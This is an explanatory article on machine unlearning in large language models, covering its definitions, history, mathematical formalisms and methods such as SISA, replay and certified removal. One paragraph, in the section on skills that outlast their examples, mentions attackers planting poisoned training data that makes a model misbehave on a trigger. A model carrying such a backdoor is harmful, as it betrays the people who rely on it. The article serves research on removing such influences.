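# Technical, legal and ethical notions of unlearning in large language models

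## What do people mean when they ask a language model to unlearn?

Machine unlearning is a field of machine learning research that tries to remove some of what a trained model has learned, usually without the expense of retraining it from scratch. The target may be one person's phone number, a newspaper's archive, a recipe for a toxin or a bias learned from the training text. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now receive requests of all these kinds.

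"Unlearning" has at least three meanings. Computer scientists mostly mean that certain training data no longer influences the model. Lawyers and regulators ask whether a company has met a duty to erase data or stop using it. People whose data, work or reputation is at stake care whether the company has given them what it owes them. A company can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

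### How a model holds what it has learned

To train a language model, a developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that start out random and run into the billions in large models. After each batch of text, the training algorithm compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually train the model further on sample conversations and feedback so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The resulting file of parameters doesn't contain the text, although the model can sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word.

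If a firm keeps Susan's phone number in a customer database, someone can find the row that holds it and delete that row. A language model has no such row, because training on one sentence containing her number shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and countless other sentences shift the same parameters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly pick out one piece of information in the parameters and delete it. Their team of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers published a version of the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

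Experiments on how models recall facts mostly support this. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the layers (successive stages of computation) that had to process the name before the model could answer "German". They replaced the internal values in the layers they were testing with values from a second prompt, about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. In two open models of about eight billion parameters each, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough by itself, so disabling the usual set might leave the model still able to recall the fact.

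The format of the question matters too. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small groups of components that a model needs for one fact in one format, such as those it needs to name the capital of France when asked an open question but not a multiple-choice one. They found such groups in all four models they examined. In one test, on the official languages of countries, switching off a group cut accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. They point out that an attempt to unlearn a fact in one format may leave it intact in others.

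However, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that for a substantial subset of named people, places and other entities, a few neurons in the early layers act as access points. Suppressing them stops the model from recalling facts about that entity alone, and the same neurons also handle its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in other model families. Even where it holds, it is probably more useful for blocking a name than for removing a fact, because a neuron that gives access to facts about Merkel, for example, need not store them, and they may well remain in other parameters.

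### What there is to forget

Language models retain some information about their particular training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call this memorisation and distinguish it from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the text. They trained hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on random data, where there is nothing general to learn. They estimate that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 675 megabytes for the largest model. As the dataset grows beyond that capacity, models memorise less and begin to generalise.

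Deletion is hard to define because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears in the training text, from latent information, which consists of patterns a model has learned across many examples and which no single example contains. Suppose one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may then state that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although nobody wrote this and it would be false if he joined by video call. It is not obvious which sentence to delete to prevent this. Concepts such as Spiderman and skills such as mathematical reasoning are much harder to trace to particular sentences.

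In *Position*, a paper against loose use of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) use the term "derived capability" for a general skill that certain training data helped to produce. They imagine a model that its developer trained on worked mathematical solutions without authorisation. If the model now fails on the original questions but still solves new problems with a skill it learned from that data, the data still influences it.

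Researchers specify what to unlearn by defining a forget set. If D is the whole training set, the forget set F contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, D \ F, contains the rest. Researchers usually compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference, the model that would result from training from scratch on the retain set alone. By that standard, the unlearned model may keep the mathematical skill only if the retrained reference would also have it.

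Many requests do not come with a forget set. "Forget Stephen King", another example from Yoon and colleagues, could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and each reading covers different text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, add that a fact may come from records nobody can identify, so a forget set that is convenient to assemble can miss some of the fact's sources. A chatbot may also store the same information outside its parameters, in a search index or in saved memories of earlier conversations. Those copies can be deleted in the ordinary way, but deleting them does not change the parameters.

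### Removal and suppression

Removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without that data. If a developer drops every page from one web domain and retrains from scratch, those pages cannot have affected the new parameters.

Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in a model's outputs, whether or not the parameters still encode it. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that learned from public code, some of it under licences that set conditions on reuse. Users found that it could generate near-copies of existing code. GitHub and its owner Microsoft added a filter to block exact matches but did not remove the learned patterns from the underlying model.

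Suppression leaves the content in the model, where a well-crafted prompt may still extract it. A filter can even require the information it hides, since software that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. Removing content from the training data may not stop a model from generating it either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Those pictures include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they do include people's own photographs, from Disney World for instance, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A language model can likewise produce a phone number that appears nowhere in its training text, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

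Researchers disagree about whether suppression should be called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removal judged against the retrained reference, and would call the rest by names such as refusal, editing and suppression. Bogen and colleagues accept that the word now covers both removal and suppression, but remark that suppression looks more like alignment, the general work of steering a model's behaviour. It is probably too late to make the stricter usage a rule for everyday speech, but there is a strong case for it wherever someone claims success. A reader told only that a model has "unlearned" a book cannot tell whether the book's influence has gone or the model has merely stopped quoting it.

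### How the word spread

The term "unlearning" predates large language models. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2000), Cauwenberghs and Poggio gave an exact method for adding training examples one at a time to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The method could also be reversed to remove an example, which they called decremental "unlearning". They used it to estimate how well a classifier would do on new data, not to protect privacy. They removed each example in turn and checked whether the classifier still got it right.

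Cao and Yang gave the field its name and much of its present purpose in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their first motive was privacy, since Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 under a ruling of the European Union's highest court. The second was security, because an attacker can spoil a malware detector by slipping false examples into its training data. The third was usability. A friend had borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after deleting the search.

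Cao and Yang wanted systems to operate "as if the data had never existed" after forgetting it. They rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended only on a small number of sums over the training data. Forgetting an example then meant subtracting its share from each sum and updating the model. A detector of malicious JavaScript that took over a day to retrain could forget a bad sample in less than a second. Large language models have no such small set of sums, because each update to the parameters depends on all the earlier ones.

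The European ruling concerned Mario Costeja González, who wanted Google to stop listing outdated information about his financial difficulties. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018, and computer scientists adopted it as a standard reason for working on unlearning. Bogen and colleagues counted 790 papers on unlearning posted to a large preprint server between 2016 and early December 2024. Of these, 106 mentioned the GDPR or the "right to be forgotten" in the abstract alone.

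The right to be forgotten prompted much research on removal, but González's case, which made the right prominent, was one of suppression. The philosopher Floridi (2023) points out in *Machine Unlearning* that Google deleted nothing. It blocked the results in the European versions of its search engine, and anyone with a VPN could still reach them. He contrasts this with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that the UK's data protection regulator ordered to delete its data after the 2018 scandal. Deleting information makes it unavailable, while blocking only makes it inaccessible, and is cheaper and easier to reverse.

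Generative models broadened the meaning of "unlearning" further. A classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs has two possible answers, but a language model can produce almost any text, and people began to ask for control over a model's outputs as well as over the influence of its training data. Authors and newspapers sued over the use of their work, and researchers proposed unlearning as a remedy. Others hoped to rid models of bias, or of knowledge useful for building weapons. By the time the Stanford researcher Ken Ziyu Liu posted *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, the things one might unlearn ranged from a set of images to the knowledge of how to make napalm. Liu thought the definition would depend on the task, the data, the algorithm and the goal.

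### Three questions about one request

Suppose Susan finds that a chatbot recites her phone number, and she asks the company to make it unlearn the number. Her request can succeed or fail at three levels.

| Level | Question | Standard of success | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Is the influence of the examples containing her number gone from the model? | A measurement against a stated reference, normally the retrained reference | Whoever has the access and the means to run the tests |
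| Legal | Has the company done what a given law, order or settlement requires of it? | The duty, as that law, order or settlement defines it | Regulators and courts |
| Ethical | Is unlearning justified, and does what the company did give those affected what it owes them? | A moral claim that stands up to argument | No appointed authority |

We can measure how close the model is to the reference, but the measurement doesn't determine whether that is close enough for Susan or for a court. The legal answer depends on how the duty is worded, since an obligation to remove her number from the training data differs from an obligation to keep it from the public.

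At the ethical level, Susan's wishes count but are not decisive. Aslam and colleagues consider only demands based on rights such as privacy and dignity, or on other moral goods, because people can also make demands without such a basis. For example, a politician might want a model to unlearn a true report of corruption.

No canonical paper sets out the technical, legal and ethical levels together; the division draws on work by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. Floridi distinguishes unavailable from inaccessible information and holds that neither law nor ethics should demand the impossible, which makes both depend on what is technically feasible. Bogen and colleagues work out where technical methods fall short of the aims of US copyright law, privacy law and safety policy. Aslam and colleagues take up the ethical side, which they think earlier critics left out by testing unlearning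 only against law and policy. They grade modes of forgetting from never having known something down to merely not acting on it. None of them divides the subject exactly this way. Floridi applies his principle to both ethical and legal requests, and Aslam and colleagues often write of "ethical and legal goals" as a pair.

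## How is unlearning defined mathematically?

Most mathematical definitions of unlearning compare the model after unlearning with the retrained reference, the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Training is partly random because the parameters start at random values and the training algorithm usually shuffles the data, so training twice on the same text produces two different sets of parameters. The definitions therefore compare how likely unlearning is to produce each possible model with how likely retraining is to produce it.

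### Exact unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) gave the first definition of this kind in *Making AI Forget You*. They had received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

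Write A for the training algorithm and A(D) for the model it produces from the training set D. Write U for the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model and has access to both D and the forget set F. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F,

U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as A(D \ F).

Ginart and colleagues stated this definition for one example at a time, but it works the same way for a set. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 retraining runs would produce a model that recites Susan's phone number. Exact unlearning must then produce such a model at the same rate, and it must match retraining's rate for every other property a model could have.

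Retraining from scratch always meets this definition, so the difficulty is meeting it with less computation. Meeting it does not make a model private. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an operation that publishes the entire dataset could support deletion in this sense.

Exact unlearning can expose people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and a website publishes the median, £40,000. Alice, who earns £60,000, asks the website to delete her record. If the website takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is £30,000, and Alice has learned another person's exact salary. Publishing a median is arguably not private even before a deletion, so the paper also constructs a task that an algorithm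 can perform once with strong privacy. If the algorithm retrains after each deletion, however, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

The definition describes a procedure, so inspecting one finished model cannot show whether it has been met. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, because each training step uses an average over a small batch of examples and two different batches can have almost the same average. The same parameters could therefore come from training with or without the example to be deleted. The paper concludes that a developer can show only that it ran a suitable unlearning algorithm, not that a given set of parameters has "unlearned" anything.

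### Allowing a small difference

*Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the practical reason for relaxing the definition: complete retraining is infeasible when deletion requests keep arriving and need a prompt response. The usual relaxation comes from differential privacy, a way of computing results so that they barely depend on any one person's data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, applied it to the removal of single examples. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions and called it (ε, δ)-unlearning. For one forget set, it requires that for every set R of possible models,

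Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] + δ.

Pr means probability, over the randomness in training and unlearning, and ∈ means "belongs to". R can be any set of models, such as all those that recite Susan's number when asked. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues interpret as an upper bound on the chance that the limit on the ratio fails. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

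Suppose that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and that retraining has a 1% chance of producing a model that recites the number. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, unlearning may have at most a 1.105% + 0.001%, or about 1.106%, chance of producing such a model. The second inequality sets a minimum of about 0.904%, so unlearning also must not make this outcome much rarer than retraining would.

With ε = 5, the upper bound is over 148%, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The second inequality, applied to the models that do not recite the number, still allows up to about 99.3% of unlearned models to recite it. The same ε does limit much rarer outcomes. If retraining would produce something once in a million runs, unlearning could produce it at most about 158 times in a million. A claim of approximate unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without the values of ε and δ.

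Requiring the parameters after unlearning to be numerically close to the retrained ones is not enough, because they can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical linear model in which each example has its own weight, which is zero unless the example was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight from 3 to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees 0.001 instead of 0 knows that the example was there. Their method adds random noise during training to hide such differences.

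Neel and colleagues also give a weaker and a stronger version of their definition. The weaker version requires only the published model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, so the developer may keep a secret model that still contains traces of the deleted data. Anyone who relies on this guarantee has to trust the developer to keep the secret model secure. The stronger version, which they call "perfect" unlearning, applies the same requirement to everything the developer saves.

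### How much one example matters

Unlearning an example can change a model a great deal or hardly at all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score that measures this for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs. For an example i with input x and label y, the memorisation score is

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[a model from A(D) answers y on x] − Pr[a model from A(D without i) answers y on x].

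If models answer correctly 90% of the time when the example is in their training data and 70% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Successful unlearning should lower the rate to 70%, because models trained on the rest of the data still answer correctly that often. A method that lowers it to zero has removed more than the example contributed.

Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score is above some fixed value such as 0.5. High scores tend to go to odd examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", where no model would predict the label without having been trained on that example. He argues that a good classifier has to memorise many such examples. If the training data contains only one picture of a rare kind of bird, nothing in the data shows whether the picture is a freak or the only sample so far of a group that will turn up again. To do well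 on such groups, the algorithm has to memorise both kinds of example, so deletion usually makes the most difference for people whose data is unusual.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to text. They replaced accuracy on a label with the share of tokens in a document that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. A document's score is the difference in average accuracy between the models that had seen it and those that had not. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, and a story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. An automated stock-options notice, which had many near-copies in the data, scored 0.04. Nobody could afford to train a leading commercial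 model 400 times, so for such models the score is more useful as a definition than as a test.

A model may have memorised an example despite its low score. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that two very similar examples can both score low even if the model has memorised both, because each makes the other predictable. If Susan's number is on two web pages and the forget set contains only one of them, the model may still recite the number even after exact unlearning.

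### Some examples or the whole concept

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. It uses "untraining" to mean removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" to mean removing the influence of the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

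Let F_full be all the training examples that show the concept, and let F be the representative examples the developer has found. Untraining should give a model indistinguishable from A(D \ F), and unlearning should give one indistinguishable from A(D \ F_full). The two coincide if F contains every training example of the concept. Otherwise they would coincide only if a model could learn nothing about the concept from the data left after removing F, which Triantafillou and colleagues don't expect in practice.

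Suppose the training data contains 20,000 documents about making a toxin, and the developer has found 500 of them. After perfect untraining on the 500, the model may know as much about the toxin as before, because it could have learned almost all of it from the other 19,500. After perfect unlearning, it should know no more than a model that had seen none of the 20,000. Unlearning therefore requires generalising from the documents the developer found to the ones it didn't, much as training generalises from examples to new cases.

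The effect of untraining depends on the forget set's memorisation score and its cross-influence, which is Triantafillou and colleagues' term for how much including one example in training changes a model's answers to another. If both are low, the model hardly changes. If the examples are memorised but have little cross-influence, the model gets worse on them and stays the same on others. If both are high, the model gets worse on other examples too.

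Guo and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy needs no change to count as having unlearned one example, because no single example had much influence on it. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest form of differential privacy, the standard bound for k examples is k times ε, so a low ε of 0.1 for one example becomes 5 for fifty. Unlearning a concept from the same model would still require large changes, since the model may have learned the concept without depending on any one example.

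The distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others on removing corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the researchers had found only part of the corruption. Triantafillou and colleagues call their own definition of unlearning a sketch, and it needs a well-defined F_full. A skill such as detecting edges in images may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out. Developers of large language models often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour, and their forget set may not have been in the training data.

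### Reserving the word for deletion

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set. They allow different measures of closeness to the retrained reference, based on the model's parameters or its behaviour. They sort the other methods called machine unlearning into five kinds, which can overlap.

| Kind of intervention | What it does | Why a retrained model may behave differently |
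|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood suppression | Makes chosen text less probable | It may still produce similar text if the retain set contains the information |
| Internal representation obfuscation | Scrambles the model's internal signals or makes its predictions diffuse | It may answer confidently from other data |
| Knowledge editing | Trains the model to give a replacement answer | It has no particular reason to give that replacement |
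| Behavioural refusal | Trains the model to say "I don't know" | It may answer correctly, partly or wrongly |
| Inference-time intervention | Changes prompts or outputs, or filters them, and leaves the parameters alone | Its behaviour does not depend on a filter that someone could bypass |

Yoon and colleagues' vocabulary is almost the reverse of the one that Triantafillou and colleagues propose. If someone wants a company to remove the influence of her blog posts from its model, Yoon and colleagues would call that unlearning, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call it untraining. If a company wants its model to lose all knowledge of bioweapons, Triantafillou and colleagues would call that unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would call it capability suppression, unless the company can specify the data and compare the result with a model retrained without it.

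Triantafillou and colleagues use different terms from Yoon and colleagues, but both want to judge deletion against a retrained model. If the forget set contains every example of a concept, both would call removing that concept unlearning. They differ over requests that begin with a concept. Triantafillou and colleagues treat these as requests about data that nobody has fully listed, whereas Yoon and colleagues see a choice of policy, since someone has to decide whether "bomb-making" includes ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues' sense of "unlearning" is probably better for common use, because it matches most of the earlier mathematical work. But the distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw is useful whatever we call it, and a developer can avoid the ambiguity by saying which data the reference model leaves out.

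### Skills that outlast the examples

Yoon and colleagues argue largely from derived capabilities, such as the skill a model gains from training on unauthorised mathematical solutions. For example, a developer might train its model on solutions written by a rival's model, which the rival's terms forbid, and the rival might then demand that the developer unlearn them. If the developer only trains its model to refuse the original problems, it will appear to have complied when the model is tested on those problems.

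But the developer wanted the solutions for the skill they would teach, not for the text. Imagine that the original model solves 80% of new problems and that a model retrained without the solutions would solve 55%. If the developer's model still solves 80% after an attempt at unlearning, the solutions' influence remains. It should solve about 55%, and if it solves only 30%, the developer has removed too much. Yoon and colleagues make the point more starkly in their conference slides than in their paper. In the slides, the retrained model loses the ability altogether.

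They accept that this is uncomfortable, because developers and users often want to keep these skills. A method designed to preserve a skill that came from the forget set may still be useful, but by their definition it is not unlearning. Data poisoning raises the same issue with an unwanted skill. An attacker may plant training examples that make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain trigger. Deleting the model's memory of those examples achieves little if the trigger still works.

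The argument follows directly from the definition, so it won't persuade someone who thinks unlearning should only be about outputs. The mathematical case is still a good reason to want the stricter definition, since the rival's complaint is about the skill. It also shows that the definition is demanding, because finding out how much of the skill came from the forget set requires the retrained model or a good substitute for it.

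### Is the retrained model the right target?

Yoon and colleagues consider five opposing views. One is that "unlearning" should include anything that makes a model forget on request, including forgetting required by a safety policy. They agree that this work is valuable, but argue that its target depends on someone's choices, while a specified forget set gives an objective comparison. Another view is that a model has forgotten enough if it doesn't answer. They reply that this may be enough for some applications, but not for those that require the data's influence to be removed or when further training could bring the information back.

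Developers are also unlikely to retrain a leading model for every request because of the cost, and they may no longer have all the data. Yoon and colleagues think this is a reason to use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before training on the forget set, rather than to change the definition. They are more sympathetic to keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", and would accept this if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and test.

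The most serious objection is that the retrained model may not do what people want. It may invent an answer because it lacks the deleted evidence, or give the forbidden answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant only to remove the data's influence, not to ensure that the model answers accurately or stays silent. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, disagree. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private information than one that never saw the data and may reveal it anyway.

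Alkhatib and colleagues propose defining unlearning by two numbers, α and β. If a model passes a test by answering correctly, then α = 0.05 and β = 0.99 require it to pass on at least 95% of inputs like those in the retain set and fail on at least 99% of inputs like those in the forget set. The model from the earlier example, which answers correctly 70% of the time after retraining, would not meet this definition. They distinguish this from suppression because a developer could meet the targets either by changing the model's parameters or by filtering its outputs.

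They also argue that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs. In their experiments, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights changed the parameters of five image classifiers by at most 2% in total, but cut their accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good argument against judging unlearning by the distance between two sets of parameters. It does not work against (ε, δ)-unlearning with small values, because R can be any set of models, including all those that produce a certain output, so unlearning can make that output only slightly more likely than retraining would. Alkhatib and colleagues are right, however, that the definition can't ensure the output is rare if retraining would make it common.

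The alternative proposed by Alkhatib and colleagues also has difficulties. They acknowledge that data protection law mostly concerns the processing of data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it, and they want separate research on what the parameters reveal. The guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling the ones used to calibrate it. They think statistical methods for changing data can manage this problem. Those methods may work when users' questions drift over time, but someone trying to extract Susan's phone number will look for prompts the developer didn't test.

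## Can the influence of training data be removed from a large language model?

A developer can remove the influence of training data from a large language model by training a new model without that data. Every method that takes less computation gives less certainty or needs special preparation. Some of these methods provably remove the data's influence, but they either require the developer to plan for deletion before training or have worked only on small networks. The methods that researchers usually apply to large language models work on any finished model and take little computation, but nobody has proved that they remove the data's influence.

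### Retraining from scratch

Retraining a model from scratch without the data to be removed is exact unlearning by definition. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual gold standard, but often impractical for language models.

If the forget set was in the web text that the model first trained on, the developer has to repeat the later stages of training as well as the first, because the training on conversations and feedback started from parameters that the forget set had already influenced. Yoon and colleagues point out that the original training pipeline may no longer be available.

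A developer that regularly trains new models can leave the data out of the next one at little extra cost. However, the data will still influence the old model for as long as people use that model.

### Splitting the data before training

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training, a way to retrain only part of a system. The developer splits the training data into shards, say 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, so an example can influence only the model for its own shard. To answer a query, the system runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.

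The developer also divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a copy, continues on the first two slices together and saves another copy, and so on. If a page with Susan's phone number is in the tenth slice of shard 7, the developer deletes the page, goes back to the copy it saved after the ninth slice, and trains from there. The other 19 models stay as they are. The new model for shard 7 was never trained on the page, so this is exact unlearning.

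Handling one deletion request takes at most a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slicing reduces that by about another third on average, and by much more if the page being removed is in one of the last slices.

The advantage of sharding shrinks when the developer handles many requests together. If 20 requests fall at random across 20 shards, each shard has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of receiving none, so the developer has to retrain about 13 shards. With 60 requests it has to retrain about 19, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only below about three requests per shard. They suggest that a company that can predict which data will attract requests, for instance because people in some countries care more about privacy, could group that data together.

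In tests on classifiers, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the pictures, so it had few examples of each category to learn from. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

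Language models would probably degrade in the same way, since their abilities depend on training one model on a very large amount of text. The system would also have to run 20 models for each token it generated. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) notes that more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and maintain. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that SISA is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a specialised training pipeline and far more storage.

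Some later systems apply the idea to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. Deletion then takes much less computation, but it is exact only for the data used to train the adapters, and the influence of the frozen model's own training data remains.

### Replaying a recorded training run

A developer can also delete data exactly from a single model if it has recorded the training run in enough detail to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that does this in four steps:

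1. Before training, the developer writes a plan that fixes the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rate (the size of the updates) and the points at which the parameters change. During training it saves checkpoints, which hold the parameters and the optimiser's state, the running averages that help to set the next update.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the first update that used any of the forget set and loads the latest checkpoint from before it.
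3. It makes a copy of the training data that leaves out the forget set.
4. It reruns the plan from that checkpoint. Wherever the plan calls for a deleted example, the system inserts a dummy text with zero weight, which contributes nothing to the update.

To check the result, Abdullah X ran each deletion twice, once on the full dataset with zero weight on the forgotten examples and once on the dataset without them. In three models, the two runs produced bit-for-bit identical parameters and optimiser states. The largest was Pythia 2.8B, where the deletion covered a random 5% of the examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the forget set was 400 of the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark about invented authors. The two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both without making their results differ.

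The method only works on a model whose training the developer recorded in this way. Abdullah X used one graphics processor at a time, with fixed software, because different hardware or software can round numbers differently. Leading models train on thousands of processors, and he has not shown that exact replay works on that many. His experiments continued the training of existing public models on small datasets, so they covered only the added data and not the original training. The log for Pythia 2.8B takes up only about 4 megabytes, but the method also needs several checkpoints, each of which takes up 11 gigabytes.

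Replay is also slow when the deleted examples are scattered, because the earliest one is likely to be near the start of the run. If m examples fall at random in one pass through the data, replay repeats about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. Deleting the random 5% from Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay saves much time only when all the deleted examples came late in the run. In a smaller model, deleting 203 examples from near the end meant repeating 41% of the updates.

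The replayed model exactly matches what the same run would have produced if the deleted examples had contributed nothing. Ordinary retraining would move other examples into the gaps, and Abdullah X found that this gave different parameters. Both models are free of the deleted examples' influence, and neither is more correct. Exact deletion may also change a model's behaviour very little. The Llama model scored almost the same on questions about the deleted authors before and after deletion. It may have learned little about them to begin with, but Abdullah X did not measure how much it knew before training on TOFU.

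### Calculating the effect of a deletion

Certified removal replaces most or all of the retraining with a calculation, and proves that the result is close to a stated reference, usually in the sense of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Guo and colleagues' method takes one step from the trained parameters w* to new parameters w̃. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the step as

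w̃ = w* − H⁻¹g.

The loss measures how badly the model fits its data. The gradient g is the slope of the average loss on the retain set at w*, and the Hessian H describes how that loss curves. The weights w* minimize the loss on the full dataset, so the gradient of that loss is zero at w*. Once the developer drops the forget set, the gradient is no longer zero, and the step estimates where the new minimum is.

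For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, which estimates the average of 2, 4 and 9. Its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)², so the average loss is lowest at w = 5. After someone deletes the 9, the average loss on 2 and 4 has a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 1 at w = 5. A Newton step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, which gives 5 − 2/1 = 3, the average of 2 and 4.

The answer is exact because this loss is shaped like a perfect bowl. For other bowl-shaped (convex) losses, the step leaves a small error, which the method hides with random noise. The proof requires a smooth loss with a single lowest point, but the loss of a large neural network has many low points and may curve downwards in some directions. Later methods add a constant λ to the diagonal of H to make the step stable, but their proofs rely on other assumptions about the loss that are hard to verify for a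 large network. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says the main remaining challenge is to determine whether these kinds of assumptions hold for models such as transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. H is also too large to compute in full. It has 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a developer could only approximate it.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods that make no assumptions about the shape of the loss. The main method first shrinks the parameters if their overall size exceeds a limit. It then trains the model on the retain set for a number of steps, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every parameter. The noise gradually hides any trace of the forget set. Finally, the developer trains the model normally on the retain set to recover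 the performance lost in the earlier steps. The guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that has been through the same noisy steps, rather than with the retrained model itself.

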